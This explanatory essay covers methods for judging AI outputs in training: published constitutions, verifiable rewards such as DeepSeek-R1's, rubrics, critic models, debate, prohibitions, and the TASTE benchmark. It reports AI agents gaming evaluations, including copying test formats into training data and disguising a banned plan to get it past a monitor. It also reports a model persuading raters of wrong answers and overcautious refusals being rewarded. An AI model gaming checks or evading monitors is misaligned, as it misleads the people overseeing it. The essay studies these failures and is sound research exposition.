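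Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and had already used an earlier version in both SFT and RLHF. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers. The company explains the reasons for the rules at length in the document, hoping Claude will extend them to new cases.

Outsiders can criticize a published text, but they can't examine a private collection of preference pairs. Publishing the text doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as it describes. In the trading-ship experiments, a model kept endorsing its charter in conversation while usually choosing profit. Whenever the text is open to interpretation, the judging model also relies on its own habits to interpret it.

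*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A model could therefore give a proposal 60% when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, so that the order alone decides which one wins. The paper averaged the two orders, which removes this effect, but the models that were most sensitive to order still tended to be the least accurate.

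### Tests and known answers

When a task has a known answer, a program can judge the response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came from simple rules. Software compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code, and checked that the reasoning was in the required format. Nobody rated the reasoning itself, but R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

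R1-Zero was also hard to read and mixed languages, often English and Chinese, because nothing in its reward discouraged this. To make a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek added human preferences back in stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, still with rules only, but added one for sticking to a single language.
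3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, added material such as ordinary writing, and fine-tuned on the roughly 800,000 examples that resulted.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on all kinds of requests, now with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The language rule is also a human preference, although a program enforces it. According to the survey, the learned rewards in the last stage could work only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. This order makes sense because a reward model is easier to exploit than an answer key.

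A test suite can be incomplete. Suppose a faulty program has an 80% chance of passing any one test, independently of the others. It passes two tests 64% of the time but twenty only about 1% of the time, so adding tests helps a lot. But the independence assumption fails in the cases that matter most. If the fault appears only for users with no last name, and every test includes a last name, twenty thousand tests won't find it.

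Checking answers can also discourage honesty about uncertainty. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A penalty of c for wrong answers changes this. Guessing then pays only if the chance p of being right satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 3, when it is more than 75% sure. Somebody has to choose c, and the right value is surely higher for drug doses than for film trivia. Many questions also have no answer key. A program can confirm that a diagnosis matches the patient's record, but not that the model delivered the news tactfully or was candid about a treatment that doctors disagree about.

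Some users see this gap in current models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concedes that there is more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz's account is an impression rather than an experiment, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which part of the training is responsible for the behavior he describes.

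### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a vague judgment into smaller ones. Someone writes a list of criteria for each prompt, a judge model decides which ones the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight. This makes it possible to use reinforcement learning on the career request, for which no test exists:

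| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives five ideas | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests steps the person could take this week | 2 | Yes | No |
| Considers leaving the profession | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Raising the last weight to 3 gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.67. The weights and criteria are opinions about what makes good career advice, even though the arithmetic is objective. If no criterion covers condescension, a condescending answer loses no points for it.

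Writing good criteria takes a lot of expert time. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 physicians produce 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Having models write the rubrics saves some of that time, but someone must then decide whether the rubrics are good. The 2026 project on long research reports used rubrics learned from human preferences, so it still relied on human raters, but at an earlier step. When Claude wrote rubrics for supportiveness and social harmony, one of them included an instruction to avoid correcting users who were wrong.

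TASTE gives some evidence on how much a rubric helps the judge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experts on 46% of pairs without the rubric the experts had used, and on 60% with it. But a judge can fail to apply a criterion it has been given. The rubric also asked judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and the models still did. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven 42% of their predictions. Removing the question from the models' input raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

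### Helping raters find errors

A developer can keep the human rater and have a model point out possible errors. In a 2022 OpenAI experiment, people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they saw a model's critiques. Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. It caught more bugs than the paid reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

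False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 10% of answers contain an error, and a critic flags 80% of those but also 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 80 bad ones and 180 good ones, so 69% of its warnings are false. A rater who trusts every warning will reject many good answers, and one who learns to ignore them will miss the errors again. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues likewise found that the model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The revisions were still generally better than the original answers, and for large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference.

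Debate assists the rater by having two language models argue for different answers. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

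In the RLHF experiment where evaluators had three minutes and a long passage, one model argued for one answer, and training made people more likely to accept it when it was wrong. Debate helps by adding an opponent with a reason to find the missing quotation. But Khan's questions had a right answer that a passage could support. If the debaters can't show the judge the decisive fact, such as whether a backup exists, the judge can only compare two confident accounts.

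People can also help each other judge. For TASTE, ten safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. Before the discussion, their preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterward, agreement reached 68% for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but discussion didn't help with less confident judgments. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which is easy to fix.

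### Prohibitions in place of preferences

All these methods still depend on judging which answer is better. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that developers should mainly teach models what is wrong. What makes an answer good depends on who is asking, what they know and what they plan to do with it, and these factors affect one another. No finite set of comparisons can capture all that, so the reward model learns surface signs instead, such as agreement with the user. On this view, errors are separate and checkable. For example, it is wrong to say that Paris is the capital of Germany, whoever asks. Each prohibition removes some bad answers without bringing others back, until nearly everything left is acceptable.

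The paper contains no experiments of its own. Its best evidence is a 2025 study in which penalizing wrong solutions to math problems, without rewarding right ones, matched PPO and GRPO. The formula for the ideal policy shows why this can work and where it stops working. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, a dull but correct one 30% and an excellent one 20%. Banning the wrong answer leaves the dull one at 60% and the excellent one at 40%. The ratio between them is still 3 to 2, because a prohibition doesn't rank the answers it allows. That hardly matters in mathematics if every allowed answer is correct, but for career advice it leaves the model with whatever leanings it got from pretraining.

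Constitutional AI is Cheng's main example, but it fits the argument badly. The principle about a wise and friendly person describes something to aim for. The AI judge applied the principles by comparing two answers, which produces a preference, and the training signal for helpfulness still came entirely from human preferences. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude's constitution makes it less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, but in that study Claude 1.3 almost always gave in when a user challenged a correct answer.

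An assistant can obey rules against falsehood and harm by answering every question with "I don't know." Anthropic's earlier raters, asked only which answer was more harmless, rewarded similar behavior. A developer could prohibit unreasonable refusals, but deciding which refusals are unreasonable requires all the context that prohibitions were supposed to make unnecessary. Prohibitions can also conflict. If someone asks whether their dog suffered before it died, and it did, rules against lying, evading the question and causing distress may rule out every answer.

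Errors can also be hard to detect. In the study of authoritative and cautious answers, raters missed most of the errors even though they could look facts up. A penalty for false statements is limited by how well a person or program detects them, and the proposed penalty for agreeing with false claims has the same weakness.

Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would keep preference learning for them. This more modest position is easier to defend, because a ban on malware or invented citations is clearer than a thousand comparisons in which answers containing them lose. But it supports using the two methods for different purposes, which is a much weaker claim than that prohibitions are "structurally superior". Cheng also predicts that more capable models will give shorter, denser and less sycophantic answers, which researchers could test.

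### Judging work that nobody can check

AI feedback is most appealing where human judgment is scarce, as in safety research. TASTE measures how far models fall short of supplying that judgment. The benchmark has 92 pairs of research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would make the same choice 77% of the time.

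The best model, Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of pairs, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so most models were indistinguishable from guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort, but did not consistently help the other models. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

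The gap may be smaller than it looks. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, so its failures were concentrated in the other 18. The experts had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone. But the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and nobody carried out the research to see which were better. A model that scored 100% would therefore have learned these researchers' taste, along with any blind spots they share.

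Models also have trouble writing research proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what research communities went on to publish, and the proposals fell well short. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their chances of success. A judge who tends to reward polish, whether human or AI, could therefore overrate them.

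Models do better on tasks where a test can judge the result. Chen and colleagues gave teams of five AI agents a small open model and had them fix one failure at a time, such as sycophancy or deception. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. Each test measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages across three to five tests. Closing 64% of the gap on one test and 16% on another counts as 32%, while closing 64% and 0% counts as 0%, so a method had to improve results on every test.

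For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Training against a single test did not generalize this way, so the variety of tests mattered. The improvements were partial. In sycophancy runs that examined parts of the system, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which researchers had submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison needs care because the researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what they find.

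Even with clear tests, the agents needed monitoring. A language model used as a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid the monitor.

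In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. People had chosen the ten failures in advance. The agents would have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has noticed or learned to measure. Finding such a failure would take the kind of judgment on which the models in TASTE did little better than chance.
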